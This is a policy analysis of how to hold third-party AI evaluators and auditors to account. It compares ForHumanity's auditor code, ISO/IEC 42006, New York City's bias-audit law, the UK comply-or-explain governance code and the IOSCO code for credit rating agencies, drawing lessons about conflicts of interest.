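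Evaluators wrote AEF-1, but none of the specialist AI evaluators is a founding member of the British consortium. Companies take part through an advisory group led by techUK. The evaluators' absence from the founding group may make the code less lenient towards their ties to developers, though the founders have interests too. BCS called for a register of AI assurance professionals before the government chose it to lead the work, and would be an obvious candidate to run one. BSI sells a service that audits algorithms and datasets. BCS also reports strong demand for credentials. *AI industry needs to 'professionalise', says deputy president of Britain's chartered institute* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports that its deputy president, Emma Logan, told a conference that four in five members wanted recognised ethical training or certification, though people who join a professional institute presumably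 value credentials more than most people do.

### What practitioners disagree about

Two months before the roadmap, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American nonprofit, published *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), a study of whether AI assurance was ready to become a profession. The researchers interviewed 15 people with experience of auditing, evaluating models, writing technical standards, or training and certifying practitioners. They asked what assurance is for, what a third-party profession could contribute, and what it would need to work well. A sample this small can bring out the main disagreements but not show how common each view is.

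The interviewees broadly agreed that assurance should check claims about AI systems and the organisations behind them, and that it takes technical, legal and risk-management knowledge. They disagreed about which activities count as assurance. Several with experience in fields such as finance wanted to reserve the word "audit" for work with defined standards, relationships and consequences, while others used it as shorthand with clients. A professional body would find it hard to discipline someone for a bad audit if its members can't agree what an audit is.

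The interviewees also disagreed about technical standards. Some thought standards would make the work clearer and more consistent, while others found that in practice standards narrowed what they could examine. Most of the field seems to want some form of certification, but the interviewees disagreed about who should provide it, and some warned that it might not make the work more effective. The interviewees expected regulation and market demand to do most to create a profession.

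The interviewees thought it unlikely that any one person would have deep expertise in all three areas and preferred teams of specialists, which weakens the case for certifying individuals. A client who checks the lead auditor's certificate learns little about whether the team included a competent statistician. Groves and colleagues recommend certificates with separate tracks for different specialisms, which would help if clients checked every team member's certificate. Personal codes are better suited to honesty than to competence, since everyone on a team can refuse a bribe even if only some of them can check the statistics.

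Groves and colleagues also recommend that training and certification show how assurance serves clients' business priorities as well as accountability. That may persuade more companies to buy audits where no law requires them. But an auditor's most useful findings are often bad for the client's business, and auditors will find it harder to report them if their profession advertises itself as good for revenue.

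### ForHumanity's certified auditors

ForHumanity, an American charity, trains and certifies people to audit AI systems against its own criteria. Bucheli's *ForHumanity Certified Auditors (FHCA) Code of Ethics*, which the charity's ethics committee wrote, puts an auditor's duty to the public above the interests of clients and employers. Auditors must reaffirm the code every year and take quarterly quizzes on it.

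The rules on independence are fairly concrete. Auditors may not:

- certify compliance that the client hasn't achieved, or deny compliance that it has;
- audit a client to which they provide preparatory services, or do both for the same client within 12 months;
- accept a fee that depends on a favourable opinion, or pay anyone for a referral;
- audit an organisation where a close or dependent relative is a director or officer;
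- lobby for legislation on a client's behalf.

Auditors must also report conflicts of interest to the ethics committee, including owning shares in the client or having recently worked there as an employee, officer or director. Unlike AEF-1's employment item, this rule covers past jobs, although the code doesn't define "recently". An auditor who conceals a conflict can lose the certificate. The code restricts the issuer-pays arrangement but still allows clients to pay their auditors.

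Anyone, including members of the public, can complain to the ethics committee. Auditors must report wilful misconduct by their colleagues. An auditor who sees a colleague break the code and cause damage that can't be undone should point out the violation, give the colleague a few days to confess to the committee, and then report it. The delay is humane, but it also gives a dishonest auditor time to prepare a false account.

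The committee has at least five members, at least two of whom sit on ForHumanity's board. The executive director can't be a member. The committee investigates in confidence, can call witnesses and decides by majority. It can issue a warning, censure the auditor publicly, suspend the certificate or permanently bar the auditor from holding it. ForHumanity publishes sanctions on its website. The board must confirm any permanent sanction. Appeals go to the executive director or the board, so an auditor barred for life may have to appeal to the people who confirmed the decision.

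Publication is the strongest part of the procedure, because it lets future clients find out about misconduct at another firm. The rule on company officers also has some force. If ForHumanity permanently bars a firm from using its audit criteria, the firm's officers and directors can't hold such posts at any other firm that licenses the criteria, so they can't close a disgraced firm and open a new one under the same scheme.

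Even so, a permanent bar takes away only ForHumanity's certificate and the right to use its material. The auditor can still offer AI audits under other criteria. The penalty would be much heavier if a government or a large group of clients accepted only ForHumanity's auditors. The International Association of Algorithmic Auditors, a membership body that also promotes professional standards, has the same weakness, because no law requires auditors to belong to it and an expelled member can still work as an auditor.

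### ISO/IEC 42006 and certification bodies

International standards address the competence of individual auditors through requirements on their firms. ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages its AI systems, including its policies, responsibilities and risk procedures. Certification bodies audit organisations against it, and UKAS has been developing accreditation for those bodies. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for the certification bodies.

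ISO/IEC 42006 takes many of its rules from an older standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1. The older standard requires certification bodies to protect their impartiality, have a process for complaints and appeals, and generally wait two years before certifying a management system they advised on. ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements specific to AI, mainly on what auditors and their reviewers must know and how the certification body calculates the length of an audit. The rules on length are useful because they prevent a client from deciding that four days is enough, as OpenAI could with SecureBio.

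An accredited body that sends unqualified auditors can lose its accreditation, so it has a reason to check their competence. But accreditation is voluntary, and an unaccredited firm can sell certificates to clients willing to accept them. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is also weak evidence of whether a particular model is dangerous, because a company can have an orderly procedure for assessing risks and still assess one badly.

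### New York City's bias audits

New York City requires independent auditors but does not license them. Its Local Law 144 took effect in 2023 and covers employers that use certain automated tools to choose whom to hire or promote. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* explains that these employers must obtain an independent bias audit each year, post the results, and tell candidates about the tool.

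The city's rules disqualify an auditor who helped to use, develop or distribute the tool. They also disqualify one who, during the audit, works for the employer or the tool's vendor or has a financial interest in either. A job with either company that ended the month before the audit doesn't disqualify the auditor. Auditors need no training, examination or membership of a professional body. The city can fine an employer that breaks the law but can't stop the auditor from working.

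The main calculation is simple. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the women's "impact ratio" is 30 divided by 40, or 0.75. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of discrimination, but Local Law 144 doesn't ban tools with lower ratios. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of the law, notes that the audits measure only this type of bias, and only by race and gender. These audits require far less skill than testing whether a frontier model can deceive its developer, so if unlicensed auditing works for any AI systems, it should work for these tools.

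Few employers published audits. By September 2023, Fleischer-Black had searched for results and asked lawyers and auditors for tips, but had found them from only five companies (*NYC AI Audit Law*). For *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators then checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected every public report they could find up to early November 2024. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits, including audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

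These figures don't show how many employers broke the law. Some had no tool that the law covered, and employers make the first judgement about whether a tool is covered. The city's rules cover a tool only if its output outweighs or overrides other factors in the decision, so an employer that thinks its managers have the final say can post nothing. Outsiders can't distinguish such an employer from one that ignores the law. The study calls this "null compliance". Nearly all the audits it found reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, or employers with worse results may have stopped using the tool or decided that the law didn't apply to them.

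In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced the AI hiring law between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the agency handled complaints and reviewed compliance. According to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations that the agency had missed, while the agency had found one. The Comptroller made 13 recommendations, urging the agency to look for violations itself.

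The fine for a first violation is at most $500, so if the agency catches about one violation in 18, the expected fine is at most about $28, far less than the price of an audit. Fines can build up daily, so an employer that is caught and does nothing can pay more. The agency had at least looked at these 32 companies, and an employer it never looks at is even less likely to be fined.

Licensing auditors wouldn't have fixed this, because most employers never reached the point of publishing an audit, but it might have improved the audits that did appear. For an earlier study, *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves and other researchers interviewed 16 people with experience of the law. They found wide disagreement about who counted as a legitimate auditor, and that auditors struggled to get data from employers and vendors. Gerchick and colleagues note that even some auditors argued that these audits were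 not holistic evaluations of the tools. A professional code could require auditors to print that warning in every report, where job applicants would see it.

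## Comply or explain in the UK Corporate Governance Code

Unlike New York employers that post no bias audit, companies listed in London must give a reason when they depart from the UK Corporate Governance Code, a set of standards for how boards of directors work. This "comply or explain" rule dates from the early 1990s, so researchers have decades of annual reports to show whether companies follow the code, what they write when they don't, and whether their shareholders mind. The same approach applies in Austria and Germany, and under the IOSCO code for credit rating agencies and the Audit Firm Governance Code.

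### Why the Cadbury Committee preferred disclosure to law

In May 1991 the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the London Stock Exchange and the accountancy profession set up a committee under Sir Adrian Cadbury. Investors had little confidence in companies' accounts, and auditors competing for clients found it hard to stand up to demanding boards. While the committee was at work, regulators shut the bank BCCI over a huge fraud, and after the publisher Robert Maxwell died it emerged that he had taken hundreds of millions of pounds from his companies' pension funds.

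Even so, the Committee on the Financial Aspects of Corporate Governance (1992), as it was formally known, advised against a statute. It thought a statute would set a minimum standard that boards would be more likely to follow in letter than in spirit. A voluntary code could describe best practice, allow some exceptions, and rely on shareholders to press companies to adopt it. If Parliament had to step in later, it could enforce standards that had already proved workable. The committee also warned that legislation would probably follow if companies didn't back the code.

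Some people doubted that this would be enough. Sir Ron Dearing of the FRC, one of the committee's sponsors, wrote a letter on the day the draft came out. According to the archive catalogue of Cambridge Judge Business School, the issues in the letter included the recommendations' lack of clout and the view that legislation would have been better.

A code that depends on companies' consent has to leave out what they won't accept. The committee toned down several proposals after the draft, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Access the report*. One was for a senior outside director to represent shareholders where one person was both chairman and chief executive.

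### From the code to the shareholders' vote

The current code has broad principles, which every company is meant to apply, and more specific provisions, from which companies may depart. Under Provision 19, for example, a chair should not stay for more than nine years, but a board is free to keep its chair longer. Board Agenda's *UK watchdog highlights governance code flexibility* (2026) names Marks & Spencer and British American Tobacco as companies that have done so.

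Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FRC guidance on comply or explain reporting* explains that a listing rule requires a company to disclose any departure from the Code and give its reasons. The Stock Exchange originally enforced this as a condition of listing. The Financial Conduct Authority, a public regulator, now makes the listing rules and can censure or fine a company that breaks them. The Cadbury Committee also wanted auditors to review the parts of the company's compliance statement that they could verify objectively, and to point out any undisclosed departure.

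A company that departs from the Code explains why in its annual report. No regulator decides whether the reasons are good enough. A dissatisfied shareholder can complain to the board, vote against re-electing the chair, or sell the shares. Under company law, shareholders can remove any director by a simple majority of the votes cast, and holders of 5% of the voting shares can demand a meeting.

| Part of the system | Voluntary or compulsory? |
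|---|---|
| Following a provision | Voluntary |
| Disclosing a departure and giving reasons | Compulsory for listed companies |
| Giving good reasons | Voluntary, with FRC guidance |
| Reading the reasons and acting on them | Voluntary |
| Accepting a majority vote to remove a director | Compulsory |

Shareholders' powers are weaker in practice than they look. A large investor that sells in protest may get a poor price, and a fund that tracks an index has to keep the shares. Voting is cheap, but a fund that owns 1% of a company pays the full cost of studying its governance and gets only 1% of any benefit. Some votes, such as the annual one on the directors' pay report, don't bind the company. In September 2026 the government proposed abolishing that vote, according to Travers Smith's *Quarterly Listed Company Update* (2026).

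### What companies write

The most detailed evidence comes from the code's early years, when it was called the Combined Code. Faure-Grimaud, Arcot and Bruno (2005), in *Corporate Governance in the UK*, studied 245 non-financial companies in the FTSE 350, an index of the largest companies on the London market, between December 1998 and June 2004. They compared annual reports with eight provisions, which gave them 10,288 cases. Companies complied in 84.7% of these, and more often as time went on:

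| Measure | 1998–99 | 2003–04 |
|---|---|---|
| Average compliance per provision | 76.7% | 91.4% |
| Directors' contracts of one year or less | 35% | 80% |
| A senior non-executive director | 57% | 92% |
| Companies complying with all eight provisions | Under 10% | 56% |

Compliance rose most on directors' contracts and the senior director, the two provisions that were new or much stricter than in Cadbury's code. That suggests the later code had some effect. But there was no comparison group of similar companies without a code, and the collapse of Enron in 2001 made investors everywhere more interested in governance.

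The explanations were much less impressive. In 17% of departures from the Code, the company gave no explanation, although the rule required one. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues sorted the rest by whether they contained specific, verifiable facts about the company. BBA gave such facts when it explained that it had not named a senior director because three non-executives had joined within the past year and the board wanted time to settle. Reuters said only that it considered the same appointment "unnecessary at present". Rentokil Initial's explanation for keeping directors on long contracts was that its board believed they were in the company's best interests.

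For a typical provision, companies gave no explanation for about two departures in ten, a general one for six and a specific one for two. The researchers didn't judge whether the specific reasons made business sense, so the share of departures with a sound reason may be lower than two in ten. In the journal version of the study, Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud (2010) describe standard explanations as frequent and discuss problems of enforcement and monitoring.

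Some companies have claimed to follow provisions that they didn't follow. The FRC's 2020 review of 100 randomly chosen companies found that an unexpectedly high number claimed full compliance but couldn't demonstrate it, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FRC report on improving comply or explain reporting* (2021). The FRC's *Improving the quality of 'comply or explain' reporting* (2026) also mentions several companies that reported full compliance despite a clear departure. Compliance rates based on companies' own statements are therefore probably too high.

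In the latest annual review, published in November 2026, 39 of 100 companies reported departing from at least one provision, up from 25 a year earlier (FRC, *Value of UK Corporate Governance Code flexibility highlighted in latest reporting review*, 2026). The most common departures concerned the chair's independence and length of service, and annual reviews of the board's performance. Macfarlanes' *Corporate Law Update* (2026) gives the 2024 figure as 28 and the longer-term level as about a third. With samples of 100, each figure could be wrong by about nine points either way, so the rise since 2025 is probably real but its size is uncertain.

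Reported departures may have increased because companies are departing from the Code more often, or because they have become more willing to admit it, which is what the FRC wants. Almost all the companies that reported departures identified the provision concerned, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Corporate Reporting* (2026). Some also described the risks and what they had done about them, but the FRC found the quality of explanations inconsistent.

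### Whether shareholders mind

Faure-Grimaud and colleagues found that most companies repeated the same explanation from year to year until they switched to full compliance. Companies would presumably have improved their explanations if shareholders had pressed for better ones. Only one company in the sample stopped complying and then gave a specific reason for a departure that wasn't temporary.

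The supermarket chain Morrison departed from six of the eight provisions and had no non-executive directors. It explained that its directors were "mindful of the provisions" and regularly reviewed the situation. Shareholders apparently didn't object while the company was doing well. Then Morrison took over its rival Safeway and, in July 2004, issued the first profit warning in its history, followed by three more. By July 2005 its shares had lagged the FTSE 100 by nearly 40%. Under pressure from shareholders, Morrison appointed its first non-executive director in March 2005 and had five by September.

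Other companies also departed from the code for years. MacNeil and Li (2006), in *Comply or Explain*, examined the explanations given by these "serial non-compliers" and considered share price performance as a factor in justifying their departures. If investors accept a rising share price as a justification, the explanation hardly matters, and they will look at the board only after the damage has begun. The equivalent in AI evaluation would be a funder who ignores an evaluator's conflict of interest until one of its reports turns out to be badly wrong.

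Shareholders are sometimes less passive. In its 2002 report, the drug company GlaxoSmithKline argued that giving executives two years' notice, along with clauses against joining competitors, protected its intellectual property. The researchers rated this explanation as good, but in May 2003 shareholders narrowly voted against the pay report, largely because of what the chief executive stood to receive on leaving. Although the vote was only advisory, the company cut the notice period to a year. Its share price had fallen a long way by then, so this case also fits the idea that investors are stricter when returns are poor.

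Explanations did contain useful information for anyone who read them. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues compared companies that complied or gave specific reasons with those that departed from the Code and gave general reasons or none. The first group's shares returned 5% a year more, and over 12% more after adjusting for company size and book-to-market ratio. Compliance alone didn't predict significantly higher returns.

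The 12% gap is too large to accept as reported. The researchers didn't adjust for momentum, the tendency of recent winners to keep rising, and the sample excluded companies that left the index before the end of 2003. Better wording also wouldn't have raised a company's share price. A vague explanation is more likely to be a sign of a badly run board.

### The arguments for and against

Flexibility is the main argument for the code, especially for small companies that may not need a full set of committees and outside directors. The FRC calls an explanation better evidence of good governance than tick-box compliance. But flexibility is of little use if companies use it mostly to avoid giving reasons. For each provision, Faure-Grimaud and colleagues therefore divided the number of specific explanations by the number of unexplained departures. The ratio was high for the provision on the senior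 director and low for the provisions on having enough non-executive directors and enough independent ones. Since 98% and 95% of companies, respectively, already met the latter two provisions, the researchers thought little would be lost by making them compulsory.

The ratio is crude because it counts trivial and important reasons equally. Still, it shows that drafters can decide for each provision whether to accept an explanation in place of compliance. A code for AI evaluators could let them explain a short testing period but allow no exceptions to a ban on fees that depend on the result.

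A code can also try out standards before they become law. Sir Win Bischoff, then the FRC's chairman, argued that flexibility had allowed more demanding standards than hard rules could, as Hinks (2015) reported in *More scrutiny on the way for 'comply or explain'*. In 2014, 94% of companies complied with all the provisions or all but one or two.

The senior director is a better example of the code's effect than the audit committee, which oversees a company's accounts and its auditor and is a common example. Cadbury's committee had retreated from the idea of a senior director in 1992, and nearly every company in the study had one by 2004. Independent audit committees were already the norm in Britain before European law required them, according to the FRC's *What constitutes an explanation under 'comply or explain'?* (2012). But about two-thirds of the 250 largest listed companies had an audit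 committee in 1992, before the code took effect, so the code mostly completed a change that was under way.

A more recent provision, Provision 29, asks boards to declare whether their most important internal controls work. It applies to financial years starting in 2026 or later. According to Macfarlanes, it superseded a similar proposal in a government bill that ministers have abandoned. In the latest review, 92 of the 100 companies reported preparing for it. A board that can't make the declaration can explain why, which a statute might not have allowed.

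Critics complain most about boilerplate and box-ticking. The FRC's *Improving the quality of 'comply or explain' reporting* (2021) blamed companies that strive to declare strict compliance, and guidance from the FRC (2026), published in March, asked investors and their advisers not to treat every departure as a failure. Investors have a reasonable defence, since a fund with shares in thousands of companies can't study every explanation, and most of those it did study would be uninformative. Companies in turn have little reason to write good explanations if nobody will read them. Guidance alone seems unlikely to change this, because the FRC has been urging both sides to do better since at least 2012.

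Investors may also be less passive than they appear, because they can raise concerns with a board in private. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues reply that a company with reasons good enough to convince its largest shareholders could print them in its annual report at almost no extra cost, so that small shareholders would see them too.

Cheffins and Reddy (2022), in *Thirty Years and Done*, would abolish both the code and the comply-or-explain rule. They argue that much of the code is now irrelevant and that expectations of disclosure and compliance have risen. If investors expect companies to comply with every provision, the code is as rigid as a statute, even though no parliament has voted for it. This is a reason to keep the code short as much as to abolish it.

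### An explanation for taking a developer's money

Expectations of explanations have grown since 1992. Cadbury's committee asked only for reasons, but a 1995 report wanted companies to "explain and justify" departures, and one in 1998 wanted them to refer to their special circumstances, according to Board Agenda. The FRC now looks for five things:

1. the background to the departure, including which provision is involved;
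2. a convincing reason for the alternative arrangement;
3. any risks, and what the company is doing about them;
4. whether and when it intends to comply;
5. plain and persuasive wording.

Suppose a code for AI evaluators has a Provision 4, which forbids an evaluator to take money from a developer whose systems it tests. An evaluator that has taken such money might write this:

> We complied with the code except for Provision 4. The board believes our funding arrangements best serve our mission and do not affect our independence. We review them regularly.

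A reader learns that some developer paid the evaluator, but not which one, how much or for what. There is nothing to check, because the rest is the board's opinion of itself. An adequate explanation would be longer:

> We did not follow Provision 4, which bars us from taking money from a developer whose systems we test. In 2026 Developer A paid us $900,000, 15% of our $6 million income, to test one model for biological risks. The tests needed a secure laboratory, which cost $850,000. Foundations B and C turned down our requests for funding in January, so without the fee we could not have run the tests. The fee gives us a reason to soften our findings in the hope of more work. Developer A therefore paid in full before testing began and had no right to approve our report. The staff who ran the tests took no part in negotiating the fee. The contract's clauses on payment and publication are on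 our website. From April 2027 a grant from Foundation D will pay for the laboratory, and we will take no more money from Developer A. If we do not receive the grant, we will announce this within 30 days.

Readers can compare the $6 million with the evaluator's accounts, read the contract clauses and ask the two foundations whether they refused. In April 2027 they can check whether the payments stopped. They can't check whether the testers stayed out of the negotiations, or whether the fee led someone to tone down a sentence. But they have enough detail to disagree with the decision, as GlaxoSmithKline's shareholders did. They might ask why Developer A didn't lend its own laboratory. If the evaluator is lying about the fee, the statement is specific enough to support a claim of deception.

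No listing rule would require an evaluator to publish either version, and its readers can't vote out its board. A large funder could partly substitute for both the rule and the vote by requiring a yearly statement as a condition of its grants and refusing to renew a grant when the evaluator's reasons are poor. The funder would have to read the statements and disclose any shares it holds in the developers.

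## The IOSCO code for credit rating agencies

Credit rating agencies grade borrowers by how likely they are to repay. Their fees come mostly from the borrowers they grade, so they have much the same conflict of interest as an AI evaluator that takes fees from developers. In December 2004, the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), an association of the public bodies that regulate securities markets, published a comply-or-explain code for the agencies. Less than three years after the code was published, mortgage securities that the largest agencies had rated AAA, their top grade, began to fail on a huge scale.

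### Rating agencies in 2004

Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch dominated the credit rating business, and most countries hardly regulated it. From 1975, staff of the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sent a few selected agencies letters accepting their ratings for use under SEC rules. Other regulators then wrote rules that referred to the same agencies. A statement at a U.S. Senate hearing called the letters "essentially regulatory license" and put the chosen agencies' share of the market at 99%.

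The designation protected the agencies from market scrutiny. A fund that may hold only bonds with a high grade from a designated agency has to use the grades even if its managers think they are unreliable. The energy company Enron kept its good ratings until a few days before it filed for bankruptcy in 2001, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Credit Rating Agencies and Their Regulation*. The agencies were heavily criticised, but investors kept using their ratings.

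IOSCO published general principles for rating agencies in 2003. Several commenters, including agencies, asked for something more detailed, and IOSCO drafted a code after discussions with agencies, bond issuers, and banking and insurance supervisors. Regulators therefore drafted this code, whereas evaluators wrote AEF-1 themselves.

### What the code asks for

IOSCO's *Code of Conduct Fundamentals for Credit Rating Agencies* (2004) has about 50 provisions. Each agency is supposed to work them into a code of its own and publish it. These are some of the more important ones:

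| Subject | Provision | What an agency should do |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 1.2 | Use rigorous methods and, where possible, check the results against history |
| Quality | 1.7 | Before taking on a rating, consider whether it has enough skilled staff and information |
| Conflicts of interest | 2.8 | Disclose how rated companies pay it, and how their other fees compare with their rating fees |
| Conflicts of interest | 2.11 | Not pay or assess analysts according to the revenue from the companies they rate |
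| Conflicts of interest | 2.12 | Keep people who work on a rating out of discussions about its fee |
| Conflicts of interest | 2.13 | Exclude staff who have certain ties to the rated company |
| Disclosure | 3.5 | Explain its methods well enough for outsiders to understand a rating |
| Disclosure | 3.8 | Publish how often borrowers in each grade have defaulted |

Provision 2.13 is stricter than AEF-1. It requires recusal where AEF-1 calls only for disclosure, and it covers a recent job at the rated company as well as a parent, child or sibling who works there now. The IOSCO code was already 21 years old when the AI Evaluator Forum wrote AEF-1, so the Forum could have copied these rules.

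Investors can use the default rates in provision 3.8 to check an agency's record. If 5% of the bonds in one grade default within five years but only 2% of those in the grade below do, something is wrong with the grading. But the check requires many similar bonds and several years of data, and agencies had neither for the newest mortgage securities. AI evaluators have the same difficulty, because they publish few findings and developers soon replace the models.

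The code allows agencies to be paid by the issuers they rate, and it does not favour any business model. It is meant to limit the harm from this conflict of interest by keeping analysts out of fee matters, but an agency's managers still know which clients pay the most.

Under provision 4.1, an agency that departs from a provision of the IOSCO code should explain where and why, and how it still achieves that provision's objective. As written, this is more demanding than the original British rule, but most rating agencies were not subject to any equivalent of the listing rule that made British companies disclose their departures. IOSCO's *International Cooperation in Oversight of Credit Rating Agencies* (2009) stated in March of that year that none of its members' jurisdictions yet required agencies to follow the code.

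### Three levels of checking

IOSCO (2007) described three levels of "enforcement", each with a different party responsible:

| Level | Question | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Has the agency published a code along the lines of IOSCO's? | IOSCO, or anyone else who reads the two codes |
| 2 | Do the departures matter to people who use ratings? | The market |
| 3 | Does the agency do what its own code says? | National regulators, under their own laws |

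At first, there was almost nothing at the third level. IOSCO had neither the money nor the legal authority to check what agencies did, and few national regulators had the authority either. In March 2005, the Committee of European Securities Regulators (CESR) advised the European Commission not to regulate agencies at EU level for the time being. It proposed instead to monitor how they implemented the code, and the agencies took part voluntarily (CESR, 2006).

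In the second review, IOSCO renamed the levels as levels of "encouraging implementation". The new name is fairer because the review involved reading documents on agencies' websites.

### The reviews of 2007 and 2009

For the first review, published in February 2007, IOSCO compared its code with those of 32 agencies in seven jurisdictions. Nine agencies, including the three largest, had codes that followed it closely. Five had adopted parts of it. Another 17 had published no code or only a minimal one, and one agency wasn't yet publishing ratings. Most of the 17 were small, and IOSCO thought some might not have heard of its code or might lack a translation. Neither explanation applied to the few that had commented on the draft.

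The larger agencies usually explained their departures from the code, including those that let analysts discuss fees. Fitch let some analysts do so because they had language skills that its marketing staff lacked. Moody's barred junior analysts from these discussions but allowed those with management duties to take part. The Canadian agency DBRS and the Japanese agency R&I made exceptions for analysts of structured finance, the business of turning pools of loans into securities. R&I argued that these analysts were senior people who understood conflicts of interest.

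These explanations are more specific than most that British companies gave in the same period. Investors could learn from them that people who influenced ratings also talked to clients about money, in two cases for the complicated products where judgment mattered most. IOSCO wanted its reviews to establish whether the market had reacted to departures like these, but neither review reports any reaction.

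According to IOSCO's *The Role of Credit Rating Agencies in Structured Finance Markets* (2008), IOSCO concluded in February 2007 that the code was mostly achieving its objectives. In April it reconvened its task force because investors had begun to doubt the ratings of mortgage securities.

To make these securities, a bank pools thousands of home loans and sells claims on the repayments in slices. Holders of the top slice are paid first, and holders of the bottom slice take the first losses. A pool of risky loans can support a safe top slice as long as not too many borrowers default at once. Banks also pooled slices of existing securities and divided them again, making collateralised debt obligations, or CDOs. The agencies' models badly underestimated how many borrowers would default together. More than 11,000 of the downgrades during the crisis were of securities originally rated AAA.

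IOSCO revised its *Code of Conduct Fundamentals for Credit Rating Agencies* in May 2008. Under the revised code, an agency should disclose if one client provides 10% or more of its annual revenue, and should bar its analysts from advising on the design of structured products that it rates. It should refuse to rate a new type of product if the data are too poor for a credible rating. It should also distinguish structured products from ordinary bonds, preferably with different symbols, so that buyers don't assume that AAA carries the same risks for both.

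IOSCO's second review (2009) examined 21 agencies, fewer than the first, largely because agencies had merged or left the business. Seven of the 21 had adopted the 2008 revisions, another 11 had adopted at least part of the 2004 version, and the remaining three had adopted little or none of the code. An adoption rate of one-third is poor, but the revisions were less than a year old and many small agencies didn't rate structured products. European agencies may also have been waiting for a law that the European Commission had proposed.

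The reviews seem to have improved agencies' written codes. Five agencies that had little or no code in 2007 had adopted much of IOSCO's 2004 code by 2009. Moody's, Fitch and R&I had brought their rules on fee discussions into line with IOSCO's, and S&P now promised that its compliance staff would be independent of the rating business. The SEC had proposed binding rules by then, so the American agencies may have been responding to those rules instead.

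The large agencies resisted some of the most important revisions. None of the big three adopted separate symbols for structured products. S&P explained that new symbols would give investors no more information about a rating and would cost market participants a lot to adopt. Under another new provision, agencies should give investors enough of their loss analysis to understand a rating. S&P promised only a "brief statement of its analytic rationale" and didn't explain why that was enough. DBRS and the American agency Realpoint listed their departures from the code and stated that they still met IOSCO's objectives, without saying how.

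A Swiss agency, Fedafin, objected to the 10% disclosure rule because some of its contracts were confidential and it had so few clients that outsiders might work out what each one paid. Many AI evaluators could make the same objection, but it is more a reason to change future contracts than to withhold the information from investors.

European regulators reviewed the codes of 24 agencies that spring. Six agencies had no code, and four of those six claimed to follow IOSCO's code anyway, according to InsureReinsure. Such a claim takes a few minutes to check, but there was no one to check it and act on the result.

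Euromoney suggested that the agencies might have adopted IOSCO's rules because the rules would not change how they did business. This slightly understates the effect of the provision on fee discussions, but it is consistent with the big agencies' resistance to separate symbols and fuller disclosure.

### What the SEC found inside the agencies

Congress gave the SEC authority to register and examine rating agencies in a 2006 act, which took effect in June 2007. SEC staff then spent ten months examining Fitch, Moody's and S&P. SEC (2008) published the findings that July, and many of them match provisions that the three agencies had supposedly adopted:

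| The 2004 IOSCO code | What SEC staff found |
|---|---|
| Have written procedures for thorough analysis (1.1) | None of the three had specific, comprehensive written procedures for rating mortgage securities and CDOs |
| Keep records that support ratings (1.5) | They didn't always record significant steps, such as why they had departed from their models |
| Devote enough resources to ratings (1.7) | Some appeared to struggle with the number and complexity of deals |
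| Monitor ratings after publication (1.9) | Monitoring seemed weaker than the work on initial ratings |
| Eliminate conflicts of interest, or manage and disclose them (2.6) | They didn't always manage conflicts appropriately |
| Publish enough about methods (3.5) | They didn't always disclose significant aspects of the process |

SEC chairman Christopher Cox said the firms often cut corners when they lacked the staff to do the job properly. IOSCO had counted all three firms among the agencies that followed its code most closely. Its reviewers had said plainly that they were only comparing documents, but an investor who took a good result at this first level as a sign of good conduct would have been misled.

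The SEC's *Summary Report of Issues Identified in the Commission Staff's Examinations* (2008) gives more detail on the conflicts of interest. All three agencies restricted analysts' involvement in fee discussions, but their policies still let key people in the rating process take part. The staff also examined who brought the agencies their business, and found that 12 banks had arranged 80% of a sample of 642 deals backed by subprime mortgages (loans to people with weak credit records). In one internal message, an employee wrote of adjusting the criteria for some CDOs "because of the ongoing threat of losing deals".

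Former Moody's employees described the same pressure. In a collection of statements by Americans for Financial Reform (2009), Mark Froeba recalled that when he joined the company in 1997, analysts most feared contributing to a wrong rating, but by the time he left, they most feared doing something that reduced Moody's market share or upset a client. Former employees may have grievances, but the SEC's documents support their account.

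None of this shows how many ratings went wrong because of conflicts of interest. The agencies also had too little historical data and received bad information about the loans. IOSCO also blamed lenders with lax standards, investors who relied on ratings instead of doing their own analysis, and regulators whose rules encouraged that reliance. An agency with no conflict of interest would probably have made some of the same mistakes.

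### Why reputation didn't protect investors

Agencies had long argued that they could be trusted because their ratings would be worthless without a good reputation. Jérôme Mathis, James McAndrews and Jean-Charles Rochet tested this argument with a mathematical model in *Rating the Raters* (2009). In their model, investors don't know whether an agency is committed to honesty or will inflate a rating when doing so is profitable. They trust the agency more as its ratings prove accurate, and stop trusting it if they catch it inflating one.

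They found that reputation keeps the agency honest only if a large enough share of its income comes from something other than rating complex products. If complex products become its main business, it will sometimes be too lenient, and once its reputation is good enough it will always inflate its ratings. An agency that investors already trust completely can't gain much more trust by turning down a bad deal. The agency therefore repeatedly builds trust and then loses it by inflating ratings. To break this cycle, they proposed that issuers pay a central platform, which would choose the agency.

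Patrick Bolton, Xavier Freixas and Joel Shapiro, in *The Credit Ratings Game* (2012), added competition and gullible investors. An agency in their model loses future income if someone catches it inflating a rating, but earns a fee only if the issuer likes the rating enough to buy it. Agencies inflate ratings more when many investors take them at face value, and during booms, when few borrowers default and bad ratings are less likely to be discovered.

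A second agency can make matters worse in this model because the issuer can go rating shopping, getting opinions from several agencies and buying only the favourable ones, so investors never see the others. Bolton and colleagues discuss making issuers pay before they see the rating and making agencies publish every rating they produce. In June 2008, New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, got the three large agencies to agree to something similar. The agencies would charge for an initial review of mortgage securities even if the issuer then hired someone else, and would disclose which deals they had reviewed.

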